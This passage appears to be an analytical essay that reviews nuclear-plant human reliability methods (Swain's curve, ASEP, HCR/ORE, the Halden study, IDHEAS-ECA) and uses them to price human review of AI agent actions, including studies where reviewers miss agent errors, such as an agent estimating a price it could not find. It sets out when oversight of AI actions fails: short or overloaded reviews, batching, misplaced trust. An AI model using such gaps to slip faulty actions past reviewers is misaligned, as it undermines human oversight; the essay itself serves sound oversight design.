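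*A time-reliability correlation for estimating the diagnosis error probability* (Jung, Kim and Park, 2024) addresses the same problem for plants with modern displays. It starts from the observation that analysts still widely use Swain's curve, although the curve is more than 40 years old.

### Late answers and wrong answers

A crew can reach a wrong diagnosis quickly, and diagnosis times alone don't show that error. In *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, Jung (2024) counted both wrong and late diagnoses in 105 simulator records from 12 crews, again in a digital control room. A diagnosis was wrong if the crew went on to the recovery procedure for a different accident or treated a single accident as several at once. It was late if it took so long that the instructors stepped in or stopped the exercise.

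| Emergency | Records | Wrong diagnosis | Late diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of reactor coolant | 49 | 6 | 2 |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Excessive steam demand | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss of all feedwater | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Station blackout | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 15 errors, 11 were wrong diagnoses and 4 were late ones. All 15 came from the three kinds of emergency that included extra malfunctions. These also took longest to diagnose, with an average of 625 seconds for excessive steam demand compared with 320 seconds for loss of all feedwater. So crews facing harder emergencies were both slower and more likely to make a wrong diagnosis, but a curve based on response times measures only the delay.

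With only 15 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that were wrong answers rather than late ones runs from about 45 to 92 per cent, even if we treat the errors as independent. Wrong answers may therefore be no more common than late ones, but they are too common to leave out.

Jung also cautions that these errors are not outright failures of diagnosis, because the exercises were part of official training and had time limits. In some of the 11 cases of wrong diagnosis, the crew might have noticed its mistake if the exercise had continued. If none of them would have, the failure probability would level off at about 0.10, a thousand times Swain's value at one hour. The true level is probably well below that, depending on how often crews correct themselves. A large experiment in Norway gives some evidence of how often they do.

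### The same five minutes, with opposite results

The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes the experiment, which used a full-scale simulator at the Halden research centre. Fourteen licensed crews from one plant dealt with two kinds of emergency, a ruptured steam generator tube and a total loss of feedwater, each in a simple and a complicated version. Thirteen teams of analysts used various methods to produce 14 analyses predicting how the crews would do on 15 defined failures, such as not isolating the damaged steam generator in time. The assessors reviewed these predictions before learning how the crews had performed.

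In the complicated tube rupture, the crew opens a relief valve to lower the reactor's pressure and then closes it again, but the valve sticks slightly open and lets through about 6 per cent of its flow. The crew has five minutes to order a second valve closed to block the leak. The position indicator correctly showed the relief valve as open for seven crews, who all gave the order in time, and wrongly showed it as closed for the other seven, who all failed to. If the indicator had made no difference, randomly dividing the crews into two groups of seven would produce this exact split only about once in 3,400 tries.

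A curve that depends only on time gives both situations the same failure probability. For five minutes, Swain's nominal curve gives 0.2, which is far too low for one group and probably too high for the other. An analyst could choose a higher or lower version of the curve, or apply ASEP's rule for misleading instruments, but would first have to find out what the indicator shows, which has nothing to do with time.

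According to the NRC, clearer signs of the leak would have appeared after the five minutes ended. So more time would probably have helped the misled crews, mainly by giving them new evidence. Another five minutes with only the same false indicator might have helped very little.

The loss-of-feedwater scenario shows how well crews recovered from false readings. Without feedwater, the steam generators boil dry, and the crew should start feed-and-bleed cooling before that happens. Under the procedure, crews start when the water level in two of the three generators falls below 12 per cent. In the complicated version, two of the three level gauges failed and kept reading above 12 per cent, so the displayed levels never met that condition. Because of simulator problems, only ten crews could be analysed. All ten started cooling in time in the simple version, but seven failed to do so in the complicated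 one.

All seven then started it between 4 and 24 minutes after the generators ran dry, within the study's 25-minute limit for preventing core damage. By then the failed gauges showed flat lines at different levels, which made the fault easier to see. This is good evidence for the assumption behind time-reliability curves, that crews with more time correct their mistakes, but it comes from a situation where the crews kept getting new information from the plant.

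In a table of response times, these seven crews would only look slow, although several had been wrong first because they read the levels without noticing that two gauges had failed. The table would also make the three crews that met the deadline look better than they should. Two of them had let the reactor's pressure rise, one by starting an unneeded injection of water and the other by failing to lower the pressure in the steam generators. The high pressure met a different condition for starting the cooling, and the NRC calls these successes spurious. The third crew did notice the failed gauges, but it had extra time because it had lowered the pressure slowly. A time-reliability curve fitted to these ten crews would count all three successes as correct diagnoses.

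Some failures did not begin with a misdiagnosis. In both versions of the tube rupture, all 14 crews eventually identified and isolated the damaged steam generator. One crew was too late in the simple version, and four others finished with less than two minutes to spare. Seven were too late in the complicated version, where a broken steam line and missing radiation readings hid the rupture.

The failure rates may not apply to other plants. The three-person crews were smaller than they would be in a real emergency, and they used screens instead of the panels they knew from their own plants. The NRC thinks the missing operator made the faulty gauges harder to spot, because the person who normally watches the levels had to take on other work. The difference between the two indicators is more reliable evidence, since both groups worked under the same conditions.

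### What analysts predicted with the curves

Several of the 14 analyses used a time-reliability curve. Two teams used ASEP, Swain's shortened procedure. For the tube ruptures, both assumed that a crew already following symptom-oriented procedures has nothing left to diagnose, so they did not apply the curve and counted only errors of execution.

| Failure | Analysis | Predicted probability | Crews that failed |
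|---|---|---|---|
| Not blocking the leaking valve, indicator shows "closed" | ASEP, no diagnosis | 0.025 | 7 of 7 |
| Not isolating the damaged steam generator in time, complicated version | ASEP with THERP, no diagnosis | 0.02 | 7 of 14 |
| Not starting feed and bleed within 25 minutes of the generators running dry, complicated version | ASEP with its diagnosis curve | 0.31 | 0 of 7 |

The first two predictions were badly wrong, but they did not use the curve. The NRC blames the method's limited guidance on when an analyst may leave out diagnosis. This is still a serious practical problem, because leaving out diagnosis sets the probability of a wrong or late diagnosis to zero. A team that assumes reviewers of AI actions only have to follow a checklist would also be setting that probability to zero.

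For the loss of feedwater, one ASEP team did use the curve and estimated a failure probability of 0.31, which the NRC considers too high. The evidence for that is weak, because seven crews in a row would still succeed about 7 per cent of the time if the true probability were 0.31. The NRC attributes the high estimate to a pessimistic assumption about how much time the crews had for diagnosis, so the error may lie more in that assumption than in the curve.

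The other ASEP team again left diagnosis out for the same scenarios. It concluded that the false gauge readings made no difference to the last chance to start the cooling, and it used one analysis for both the simple and the complicated version. Two teams applying the same method to the same scenario therefore disagreed on whether to use the curve.

EPRI's team first used only the decision trees and missed important problems in the tube ruptures. For the loss of feedwater, it added the HCR/ORE curve and summed the two results. According to the NRC, this made the estimates too high because lack of time became a main cause of predicted failure in cases where it had no detectable effect on the crews.

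A Finnish team's method did best among those driven by time, at least on the tube ruptures. It combined a time curve with experts' ratings of five other factors, including training and mental load. Its estimates mostly fell within the range the data allowed and ranked the failures correctly by difficulty. But they made the hardest failure only about ten times as likely as the easiest, which the NRC thinks is too small a difference. The team also had trouble identifying what made the scenarios hard, so its numbers may be about right partly for the wrong reasons, and such a method might do worse on a different emergency.

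Swain presented ASEP as somewhat cautious, so that an analyst could use it without much expertise. The Halden results don't support relying on that caution, because no method's estimates were consistently too high or too low. The NRC warns against treating ASEP as a source of safe upper estimates.

The experiment provides little evidence about low failure probabilities. If none of 14 crews fails, the 90 per cent range for the true failure probability is about 0.0001 to 0.13. Swain's values for 10 minutes to an hour all lie within that range or at its edge.

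It also couldn't separate a method's faults from those of the people using it, since most methods had only one team. The NRC followed it with the smaller US HRA Empirical Study, which had several teams apply the same method and looked at how analysts use plant visits. Analysts' choices matter for methods driven by time. With the two ASEP teams at Halden, the choice to skip diagnosis affected the result more than any reasonable adjustment to the curve.

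### How ASEP's other half did in operators' examinations

A much larger data set covers the steps after diagnosis. American operators have to requalify on a simulator, where an examiner passes or fails them on specific critical tasks. Gore and colleagues collected results for 4,071 such tasks from examinations held between February 1991 and December 1992. Operators failed 45 of them, or 1.1 per cent.

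Four experienced examiners, working with a specialist in human reliability, then used ASEP to estimate the failure probability for a random sample of 162 tasks. Scaled up to all 4,071 tasks, their estimates implied 89 failures, about twice as many as occurred. The gap is nearly five standard deviations, too large to be explained by chance.

The average conceals a more awkward pattern. Gore and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups by the size of the ASEP estimate and compared each group with the failures:

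| ASEP estimate | Average estimate | Observed failure rate | Failures expected | Failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 30 | 25 |
| 0.022 to 0.042 | 0.032 | 0.019 | 27 | 16 |
| 0.049 and above | 0.076 | 0.009 | 32 | 4 |

ASEP's low estimates of failure rates were about right, but its highest were eight times too high. Operators failed the tasks rated hardest about as rarely as those rated easiest. A further test found a positive relationship between the estimates and the true failure rates, but an analyst who trusted the ranking would still have worried about the wrong tasks fairly often.

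These results concern individuals, and the examiners counted a task as failed even if a colleague corrected the mistake. The results also aren't evidence for or against the curve itself. Operators following symptom-oriented procedures in an examination seldom have to identify the accident, and the examiners rarely needed ASEP's diagnosis table.

A small trial before the main study suggests how much such estimates depend on who makes them. Two of the examiners, after the same initial training, estimated five tasks separately, and their estimates differed by up to a factor of four. After the specialist reviewed their work, the largest difference was 40 per cent. The review made the estimates more consistent, but it also means one person's judgement influenced all of them.

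### Changing the curve at Gösgen

The choice of curve can change the estimated risk of a whole plant. Kancev and Hausherr ran the risk model for the Gösgen plant in Switzerland twice, using Swain's curve for diagnosis in 25 operator actions the first time and HCR/ORE the second. Both runs used THERP's values for execution. The estimated frequency of core damage was about 33 per cent lower with HCR/ORE.

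Going by the printed probabilities, switching from Swain's curve to HCR/ORE lowered 12 of the 25, raised 11 and left 2 unchanged, so HCR/ORE is not consistently the more optimistic method. The paper's percentages don't always match these probabilities. For example, action 18 rises from 0.0052 to 0.0053, but the printed change is −56 per cent. The 25 probabilities add up to 0.28 with Swain's curve and 0.72 with HCR/ORE. Total risk still fell, presumably because the actions whose probabilities fell lie on the more important paths to core damage.

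The direction of the change follows the median response time closely:

| Action | Adjusted median response time | With Swain's curve | With HCR/ORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 min | 0.014 | 0.0034 |
| 1 | 1.6 min | 0.057 | 0.024 |
| 15 | 3.9 min | 0.0097 | 0.0095 |
| 17 | 5.0 min | 0.0034 | 0.029 |
| 11 | 5.0 min | 0.047 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 111 min | 0.0045 | 0.053 |

All 12 actions that became less likely to fail had adjusted medians below four minutes. All ten with medians of five minutes or more became more likely to fail, the slowest by a factor of 12. One would expect this when a curve in multiples of the median replaces a curve in minutes.

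The comparison didn't check either answer against a crew, so the lower core damage frequency isn't evidence that the plant is safer or that HCR/ORE is more accurate. The inputs are also weaker than the phrase "simulator data" suggests. Kancev and Hausherr used EPRI's generic sigmas from 1990. The unadjusted medians look like estimates because they are all round numbers (2, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 60 minutes), and the adjustments to them use the old HCR coefficients that EPRI has dropped.

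### Time, context and the case for keeping the curves

The two groups at Halden with the leaking valve illustrate an objection that critics had raised long before. Dougherty argued in 1993 that human reliability analysis has to deal with context, the particular situation a crew is in. The NRC made a related complaint in its 2006 review of methods, that time in these curves stands in for every underlying cause of error. The cause in the valve case was a false indicator. An analyst who had only the curve would have recommended more time, but the crews needed a better indicator or a second reading to check it against.

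The consultancy Jensen Hughes (2020) makes much the same division in slides that sort THERP into what works and what needs improvement. According to the slides, THERP's treatment of execution works well for many scenarios at nuclear plants, but the method lacks a model of cognition.

One advantage of the curves is that anyone can check the calculation. Kancev and Hausherr describe HCR/ORE as straightforward and traceable once the analyst has settled the inputs, and they consider its use of crew data a strength. The NRC also credits ASEP with traceability. A reader who disagrees with a result can find the number of minutes used to calculate it and substitute another. But traceability only helps with errors that are visible in the written analysis. The ASEP analysts' decision to leave out diagnosis was easy to trace, yet their analysis still gave an error probability of 0.025 for a task that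 every crew got wrong.

Methods built around context also had problems at Halden. ATHEANA, an NRC method in which analysts search for situations that could lead a crew into error, produced good accounts of what might go wrong in most of the harder cases. Its probabilities for the tube ruptures mostly didn't match the crews' performance. Its probabilities for the loss of feedwater matched very closely, but by then the ATHEANA team had seen how the same crews handled the first set of emergencies. The probabilities came from a panel of experts, and the NRC doubts that another panel would give the same ones. More generally, the NRC found that a richer account of how a crew could fail did not reliably lead to a more accurate probability.

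The objection from context seems right about what the curves leave out, but that alone is not a reason to drop them. Time mattered to the crews at Halden, since all seven that missed the first deadline for feed and bleed met the second. An analyst needs separate estimates for running out of time and for getting the answer wrong with time to spare.

### Separating the two failures: IDHEAS-ECA

After Halden, the NRC and EPRI began work on IDHEAS, a method meant to combine the better features of the existing ones. The NRC's later version for assessing events and plant conditions, IDHEAS-ECA, calculates two probabilities and combines them.

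The first, Pt, is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. The analyst describes both times as distributions, so uncertainty about the deadline counts as well as differences between crews. The second, Pc, is the probability of a cognitive failure by a crew that has enough time. To estimate it, the analyst considers whether people could fail to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do, carry out the action or coordinate with other teams. The probability of each failure depends on conditions such as unreliable information, unfamiliar scenarios and complex tasks. The human error probability is then

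HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

The crew succeeds only if it avoids both kinds of failure. When both probabilities are small, the result is close to their sum.

In an invented example, a crew needs a median of 4 minutes with a sigma of 0.6. The time available has a median of 12 minutes, but the analyst isn't sure how fast the plant will heat up and gives it a sigma of 0.3. If both are lognormal and independent, the two sigmas combine as √(0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.67, and

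Pt = 1 − Φ( ln(12 / 4) / 0.67 ) = 0.051

With a deadline of exactly 12 minutes, Pt would be 0.034, so uncertainty about the deadline alone raises it by half. If the analyst's assessment of the displays, training and procedure gives a Pc of 0.02, the human error probability is 1 − 0.98 × 0.949, or 0.070.

| Median time available | Pt | Pc | Human error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 min | 0.051 | 0.02 | 0.070 |
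| 24 min | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.024 |
| 48 min | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.020 |

Extending the deadline from 12 to 24 minutes removes about two-thirds of the risk, but extending it again to 48 removes very little, because nearly all the remaining risk is the chance of getting the answer wrong (Pc). At 24 minutes, halving Pc with a better display would reduce the total to 0.014, lower than any extension of the deadline could bring it. Pc corresponds to the time-independent miss share, and the formula includes it alongside the time curve.

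For the leaking valve at Halden, the false indicator would raise Pc towards 1, while Pt would be the same for both groups of crews. The method could then at least give different answers for the two groups, though an analyst who didn't know about the indicator would still miss the difference.

The separation is imperfect. With the leaking valve, clearer evidence would have come later, so the chance of a wrong answer depended partly on the deadline. The misled feedwater crews are harder still to classify, because they were wrong at first and right within the next 25 minutes. An analyst who includes their mistake in Pc and also uses their long response times to estimate the time required counts the same failure twice. The analyst therefore has to decide whether a corrected mistake is a wrong answer or a slow one. That decision is simpler when a reviewer is approving an irreversible payment,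 because pressing "approve" leaves no chance to correct a mistake.

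## Pricing a review step with a borrowed curve

A failure probability doesn't tell an operator how long reviewers should spend on each AI action. That also depends on what their time costs and how much a missed fault loses:

cost per action = w × t + q × L × P(t)

Here w is the cost of a reviewer-minute and t is the review time in minutes, after subtracting the delays covered earlier. The share of actions that are faulty is q, the loss from each missed fault is L, and P(t) is the probability of missing a fault in a review of t minutes. A borrowed curve supplies P(t) from the response times of reactor crews. The curve leaves out faults that no amount of time would reveal, so the formula gives a lower bound.

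### Four hundred actions a day

Suppose an AI agent takes 400 actions a day, 1 per cent of them are faulty, and each missed fault costs $20,000. A minute of a reviewer's time costs $1.50, and an action runs unless someone stops it before the time expires. All of these numbers are invented. Without review, the four faulty actions would cost $80,000 a day, an average of $200 for each of the 400 actions.

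P(t) comes from the HCR/ORE formula, with a median of 2 minutes and a sigma of 0.7. The median is also invented. The *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* (2012) give 0.7 as the average sigma for responses to an alarm or changed reading in boiling water reactors.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer spends the whole time allowance on a sound action, because there is no fault to find. It counts the same time for faulty actions, which overstates the cost by less than ten cents per action.

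| Review time | Probability of a missed fault | Reviewer's time | Expected loss | Cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 0.976 | $0.75 | $195.23 | $195.98 |
| 2 min | 0.50 | $3.00 | $100.00 | $103.00 |
| 5 min | 0.095 | $7.50 | $19.05 | $26.55 |
| 8.6 min | 0.019 | $12.90 | $3.72 | $16.62 |
| 10 min | 0.011 | $15.00 | $2.15 | $17.15 |
| 20 min | 0.0005 | $30.00 | $0.10 | $30.10 |

Cost is lowest when reviewers spend about 8.6 minutes on each action. They would find half of the faults in 2 minutes, but each fault they miss costs as much as 222 hours of review. At 8.6 minutes per action, the operator needs about 57 reviewer-hours a day, or about seven people working eight-hour days. An action worth less than $16.62 to the operator isn't worth taking.

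### When another minute stops paying

Review should continue until another minute would cost more than the loss it prevents. Each extra minute costs $1.50. Going from 5 to 6 minutes prevents $7.40 of expected loss per action. Going from 8 to 9 prevents $1.60, which barely covers the cost, and going from 9 to 10 prevents $1.02. The reviewer should therefore stop between 8 and 9 minutes.

In calculus terms, the slope of the cost is zero where w = q × L × f(t). Here f(t) is the density of response times, which gives the chance per minute that a reviewer finds a fault at time t. For a lognormal curve this equation has an exact solution:

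t = T½ × exp(σz), with z = −σ + √(σ² − 2 ln K) and K = w σ T½ √(2π) / (qL)

In the illustration, K is 0.0263, so z is 2.087 and t is 2 × exp(0.7 × 2.087), or 8.6 minutes. An operator doesn't need to use exactly this time, because the cost stays below $18 between 7 and 11 minutes.

The equation has a second solution, at about 10 seconds, where the cost is at a peak. Up to that point, each additional second of review costs more than it prevents, so an operator who added time only while the next second saved money would never start reviewing. A ten-second review costs 25 cents and prevents about 4 cents of loss, which makes it slightly worse than no review. A review must last more than about 16 seconds to save more than it costs. These times depend on the extreme left tail of the lognormal, for which there is no good evidence. A safer conclusion is that a very short review is worth paying for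 only if it finds faults far more often than this curve predicts.

### How much the answer depends on the curve

Costs are higher on Swain's median curve, from the Sandia National Laboratories handbook. The probability of failure is 0.1 at 10 minutes and 0.01 at 20, so each action costs $35 at 10 minutes and $32 at 20. Interpolating between these points on logarithmic scales gives a minimum of about $28 at about 14 minutes.

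Even that is too low, because expected cost depends on the mean failure probability, which here is 2.7 times the median. Using the mean, the cost is about $68 at 10 minutes and $35 at 20 minutes.

The fire guidelines also give bounds of 0.40 and 1.00 for the sigma of 0.7. Swain's upper curve, for crews that haven't practiced the event, is relevant too.

| Curve | Best review time | Cost per action | Reviewer-hours a day |
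|---|---|---|---|
| HCR/ORE, σ = 0.4 | 5.5 min | $9 | 37 |
| HCR/ORE, σ = 0.7 | 8.6 min | $17 | 57 |
| HCR/ORE, σ = 1.0 | 11.5 min | $25 | 77 |
| Swain, median curve | 14 min | $28 | 94 |
| Swain, upper curve | 24 min | $43 | 163 |

Staffing varies widely across the table, but the table doesn't show how much an operator would lose by choosing the wrong row. If the operator allows 8.6 minutes and sigma turns out to be 1.0, the cost is $27 per action, only $2 above the minimum. If Swain's upper curve is right, though, reviewers find nothing in 8.6 minutes and the cost is $213 instead of $43. The opposite mistake, allowing 24 minutes when sigma is 0.7, adds $20. An operator who can't tell which curve applies should therefore lean towards the longer review.

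An error in the median is also expensive. If reviewers need a median of 4 minutes, an 8.6-minute allowance costs $40 per action, while the best allowance, 14 minutes, costs $28. The median is easier to measure than the tail, so it is the first number to replace when refitting the curve with local data.

The NRC advises anyone checking a plant's analysis to ask why generic values from EPRI's experiments should apply to that plant. It also advises analysts to look carefully at any use of HCR/ORE for actions that procedures don't cover. Judging an unfamiliar database command resembles those experiments much less than another reactor crew's work does, so the dollar figures here only illustrate the method.

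### Mistakes about the fault rate

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates the best checking time for AI drafts in a similar way, but measures a missed error by the minutes of later work it causes. The model uses an exponential curve, on which a reviewer who hasn't found a fault yet has the same chance of finding it in the next minute, however long they have already looked. With the same median of 2 minutes and the dollar figures above, an exponential curve gives a best time of 11 minutes and a cost of $21.

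On that curve, each tenfold fall in the AI's fault rate shortens the best review time by the same number of minutes, and the number of missed faults stays constant until review is no longer worthwhile. The lognormal curve gives nearly the same result. If the fault rate in the illustration falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the best review time falls from 8.6 minutes to 4.3. Missed faults fall only from 1.8 to 1.4 per 10,000 actions, because the operator uses most of the improvement to shorten reviews.

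That is sensible if the operator is right about the fault rate. If the operator believes the rate is 0.1 per cent but it is still 1 per cent, the 4.3-minute review costs $34 per action, $18 more than the best review length. An operator who instead assumes 10 per cent would review for about 14 minutes and lose only $5 per action. Lijo finds the same asymmetry with the exponential curve and recommends erring on the side of distrust.

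Lijo also ran an experiment with AI reviewers, who checked financial briefs by looking up figures one at a time. Thirty per cent of the briefs were faulty. Reviewers who were told the rate was 3 per cent made about seven fewer lookups, out of a possible nine, than those told the true rate, and they let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. Those told the true rate let none through. This is good evidence that a wrong fault rate can ruin a review by shortening it, at least for one AI model whose instructions stated the cost of each lookup and each error, but it isn't evidence about people.

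On the lognormal curve, review stops being worthwhile when the fault rate falls to about 0.03 per cent, or one faulty action in 3,400. Just above that rate, the best review still takes 2.2 minutes, so it makes sense either to give a review adequate time or to skip it.

As Lijo points out, to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below such a threshold, an operator needs to audit about three divided by the threshold actions and find no faults. For a threshold of 0.03 per cent, that means about 10,000 actions, or the agent's entire output for 25 days. The audits also have to be good enough to find the faults. Few operators will be able to justify dropping review this way unless a missed fault costs much less than $20,000.

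### Ten and a hundred times as many actions

Suppose the agent's output grows and the operator keeps the same seven reviewers, with 57 hours a day between them.

| Actions a day | Faulty actions | Time per action | Probability of a missed fault | Faults caught a day | Loss a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 8.6 min | 0.019 | 3.9 | $1,500 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 52 s | 0.89 | 4.6 | $708,000 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 5.2 s | 0.999996 | 0.0014 | $8.0 million |

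Swain's curve is the first to become unusable, because the time per action falls below one minute when the agent takes more than about 3,450 actions a day. At 52 seconds per action, reviewers get no credit under either Swain's curve or the old HCR model. Under the HCR/ORE formula, they would still catch 4.6 faults a day, worth about $92,000, but that estimate comes entirely from the fast end of a fitted curve.

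At 5 seconds per action, the formula predicts that the seven reviewers will catch about one fault every two years. This prediction is not a measurement, though it agrees with common sense. The operator would be paying more than $5,000 a day for a review step with almost no effect.

Even 52 seconds may be optimistic, because reviewers with a long queue could also have a longer median. In a worked example from EPRI and NRC, a crew takes a median of 5 minutes to respond to an alarm. The crew doesn't acknowledge the alarm for the first 4 minutes because it is busy sending out the fire brigade and working through a procedure. A median measured on reviewers with only one request to handle would not include this kind of delay.

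*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes the same limit for patent offices, courts and peer review. If the number of submissions times the time each one needs exceeds the reviewers' total time, some submissions go unreviewed or all of them get a less thorough review. Naito cites evidence that when a promotion cuts the hours patent examiners have for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid.

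Hiring would solve the problem in the illustration. With 4,000 actions a day, about 72 reviewers could give each action 8.6 minutes, and the cost per action would still be $16.62. With 40,000 actions, the operator would need about 720 reviewers. Hiring is the right answer under the formula, which assumes that the operator can hire any number of equally good reviewers at the same rate.

Naito shows why hiring may not keep up. If the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. A cap on the work admitted for review limits the growth itself. Patent offices can't easily refuse applications, but the operator of an AI agent can limit how many actions it takes, though the operator then loses the value of the work the agent doesn't do. With seven reviewers and 4,000 actions, each action costs $178 in review time and expected losses, so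 a cap is better unless the extra actions are worth more than that.

### What each remedy changes

Besides hiring or capping the load, an operator can change one of the terms in the formula. The table shows the effect of four such changes on the original 400 actions a day, assuming the operator can buy as much review time as is worthwhile.

| Remedy | Term it changes | Invented assumption | Best review time | Cost per action |
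|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 8.6 min | $16.60 |
| Block on expiry | Loss when nobody answers | Stopping a sound action costs $10 | 3.1 min | $7.30 |
| Review by risk | Fault rate, which now differs between actions | 20 per cent of actions contain 80 per cent of faults | 11.9 or 5.9 min | $14.00 |
| Group actions | Median response time | The median falls from 2 minutes to 1.1 | 5.5 min | $10.40 |
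| Make actions reversible | Loss per fault | The average loss falls to $2,000 | 4.3 min | $9.20 |

Holding actions longer is the simplest remedy, and it helps if the deadline is too short. Extending the review from 5 to 8.6 minutes saves about $10 per action after paying for 24 more reviewer-hours a day. The delay also costs money, because 99 per cent of the held actions are sound. If each minute of waiting costs the business 50 cents, the best review time falls to 8 minutes and the cost rises to about $21. A longer hold doesn't help when reviewers are already fully occupied. If an operator with 4,000 actions a day held each one for an hour, seven reviewers would still have only 52 seconds to review each action.

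Blocking an action when review time runs out avoids the $20,000 loss in those cases but also stops some sound actions. If each sound action stopped costs $10, the best time limit is just over 3 minutes. Reviewers then run out of time on about 27 per cent of actions, so the system blocks about 105 sound actions a day.

If reviewers run out of time equally often on sound and faulty actions, an operator can decide whether to run or block unanswered actions by default without relying on the curve from reactor crews. An unanswered action then has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, so letting it run loses $200 on average. Blocking it is cheaper if stopping a sound action costs less than about $202.

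The $7.30 is less certain, because a reviewer now has to approve each sound action. The calculation assumes that deciding an action is safe takes as long as finding a fault, which can't be checked using data from crews responding to real alarms. It also assumes that nobody approves a faulty action by mistake. If reviewers wrongly approved one in twenty of the faulty actions they answered, the cost would rise by about $7, roughly doubling it.

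Reviewing only a random sample is a poor way to save money, because a reviewed action costs $16.62 and an unreviewed one costs $200. Skipping a random tenth of the actions raises the average cost to $35. Sampling makes sense only when reviewers are scarce. With 4,000 actions a day and seven reviewers, the best plan is to spend 2.2 minutes on each of about 1,540 actions and let the rest run unreviewed. That catches 8.7 faults a day, nearly twice as many as spending 52 seconds on every action. There is then a strong case for hiring, because an additional reviewer-minute would cost $1.50 and prevent about $50 of losses.

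Choosing actions by risk works much better. If a risk score can pick out 800 actions that contain 32 of the 40 faults, the same seven reviewers have 4.3 minutes for each action and catch about 28 faults. The other 12 still cost nearly $250,000 a day. The score is less valuable when there are enough reviewers to cover every action, because it then saves less than $3 per action by moving time from safer actions to riskier ones. The operator also has to build the score and keep checking some low-risk actions to see whether it still works.

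An AI tool could go further and point to the suspected fault, which would also shorten the median. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this for checks on food-assistance payments in the United States. In the simulation, choosing cases by risk score alone costs about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags. Much of that advantage comes from the assumptions. The paper assumes that a reviewer takes 5 minutes to check a flag and corrects a real error 80 per cent of the time, while searching one part of a case without a flag takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. It also assumes that 80 per cent of flags are correct, and says AI's ability to find these errors is still largely unproven.

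The simulated tool can't flag income that an applicant never declared, because the file contains no sign of it. A tool that reads only an agent's request would likewise miss any fault that doesn't show in the request, and a reviewer who looks only at the tool's flags would miss it too, however much time they had.

Grouping related actions saves time if the reviewer has to read the same background for all of them. Suppose the reviewer spends 1 of the 2 minutes on background and a group has ten actions. Each action's share of the background is then 6 seconds, so the median falls to 1.1 minutes per action. If sigma doesn't change, the cost falls to $10.40. The reviewer still needs 5.5 minutes per action, or 55 minutes for the group. An operator who allows only 8.6 minutes for the whole group, the time meant for a single action, cuts the review to 52 seconds per action, at a cost of about $129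 each. The first action also has to wait until the tenth is ready, and one careless approval can release all ten.

Making actions reversible reduces the loss from each missed fault, but a partial reduction in loss lowers the cost per action by a smaller percentage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. Restoring the agents' earlier state would have been enough to recover from the failure in 35 of them. If a rollback eliminated the loss in the same share of the illustration's missed faults, the average loss would fall by 37 per cent. The cost per action would fall by only 10 per cent, to about $15, because most of it is the reviewer's time. The cost would fall to $9.20 only if reversibility cut the average loss by nine-tenths.

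The figure of 35 in 95 is a rough guide at best. An AI model did the annotation, and most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions, which change less in the outside world than payments do. In 56 of the runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Wang and colleagues also warn that a restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made, since restoring its memory doesn't reverse the payment.

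A rollback also works only if someone notices the fault while it can still be undone. In 72 per cent of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. An operator who makes actions reversible therefore has to pay for snapshots and a later check, and the formula's reduced loss applies only to the faults that this check finds in time.

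## What studies of people reviewing AI output show about time and missed faults

The chance of missing a fault in the cost formula comes from reactor crews. An experiment would give a better curve if it randomly assigned people different amounts of time to review AI-written work or an agent's actions, then counted the faults they missed with each amount. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment as of December 2026.

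Several studies from 2025 and 2026 count missed faults, and most also record how long people took. Recorded time is much weaker evidence of the effect of review time than assigned time, because the reviewers chose when to stop. Suppose experts spend 10 minutes on a review and find 70 per cent of faults, while novices spend 5 minutes and find 20 per cent. Longer reviews would then be associated with finding more faults, but if the novices don't know what to look for, another 5 minutes might not help them.

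### Checking a computer-use agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three worked out the right answer.

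In the next study, people checked finished answers with one of three kinds of summary. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants caught 39 per cent of wrong answers and spent an average of 7.1 minutes on them; with a cited text summary, 52 per cent and 4.9 minutes; and with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, 65 per cent and 9.0 minutes. Participants were slowest and caught the most with the checklist, but they were slower with the flowchart than with the text summary and caught fewer. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so even the ranking is uncertain. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

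The last study compared Magentic-UI's original display with a new one built around the checklist. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer, after which a timer turned red. The published percentages and averages imply these counts for the wrong answers:

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Average time when caught | Average time when missed | Confidence when missed (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
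| Original | 13 of 24 | 271 s | 252 s | 3.6 |
| New | 13 of 24 | 230 s | 234 s | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent with the new display, but only because participants no longer rejected two correct answers. They caught no more errors than before, although they caught them faster, and they were more confident when they missed one.

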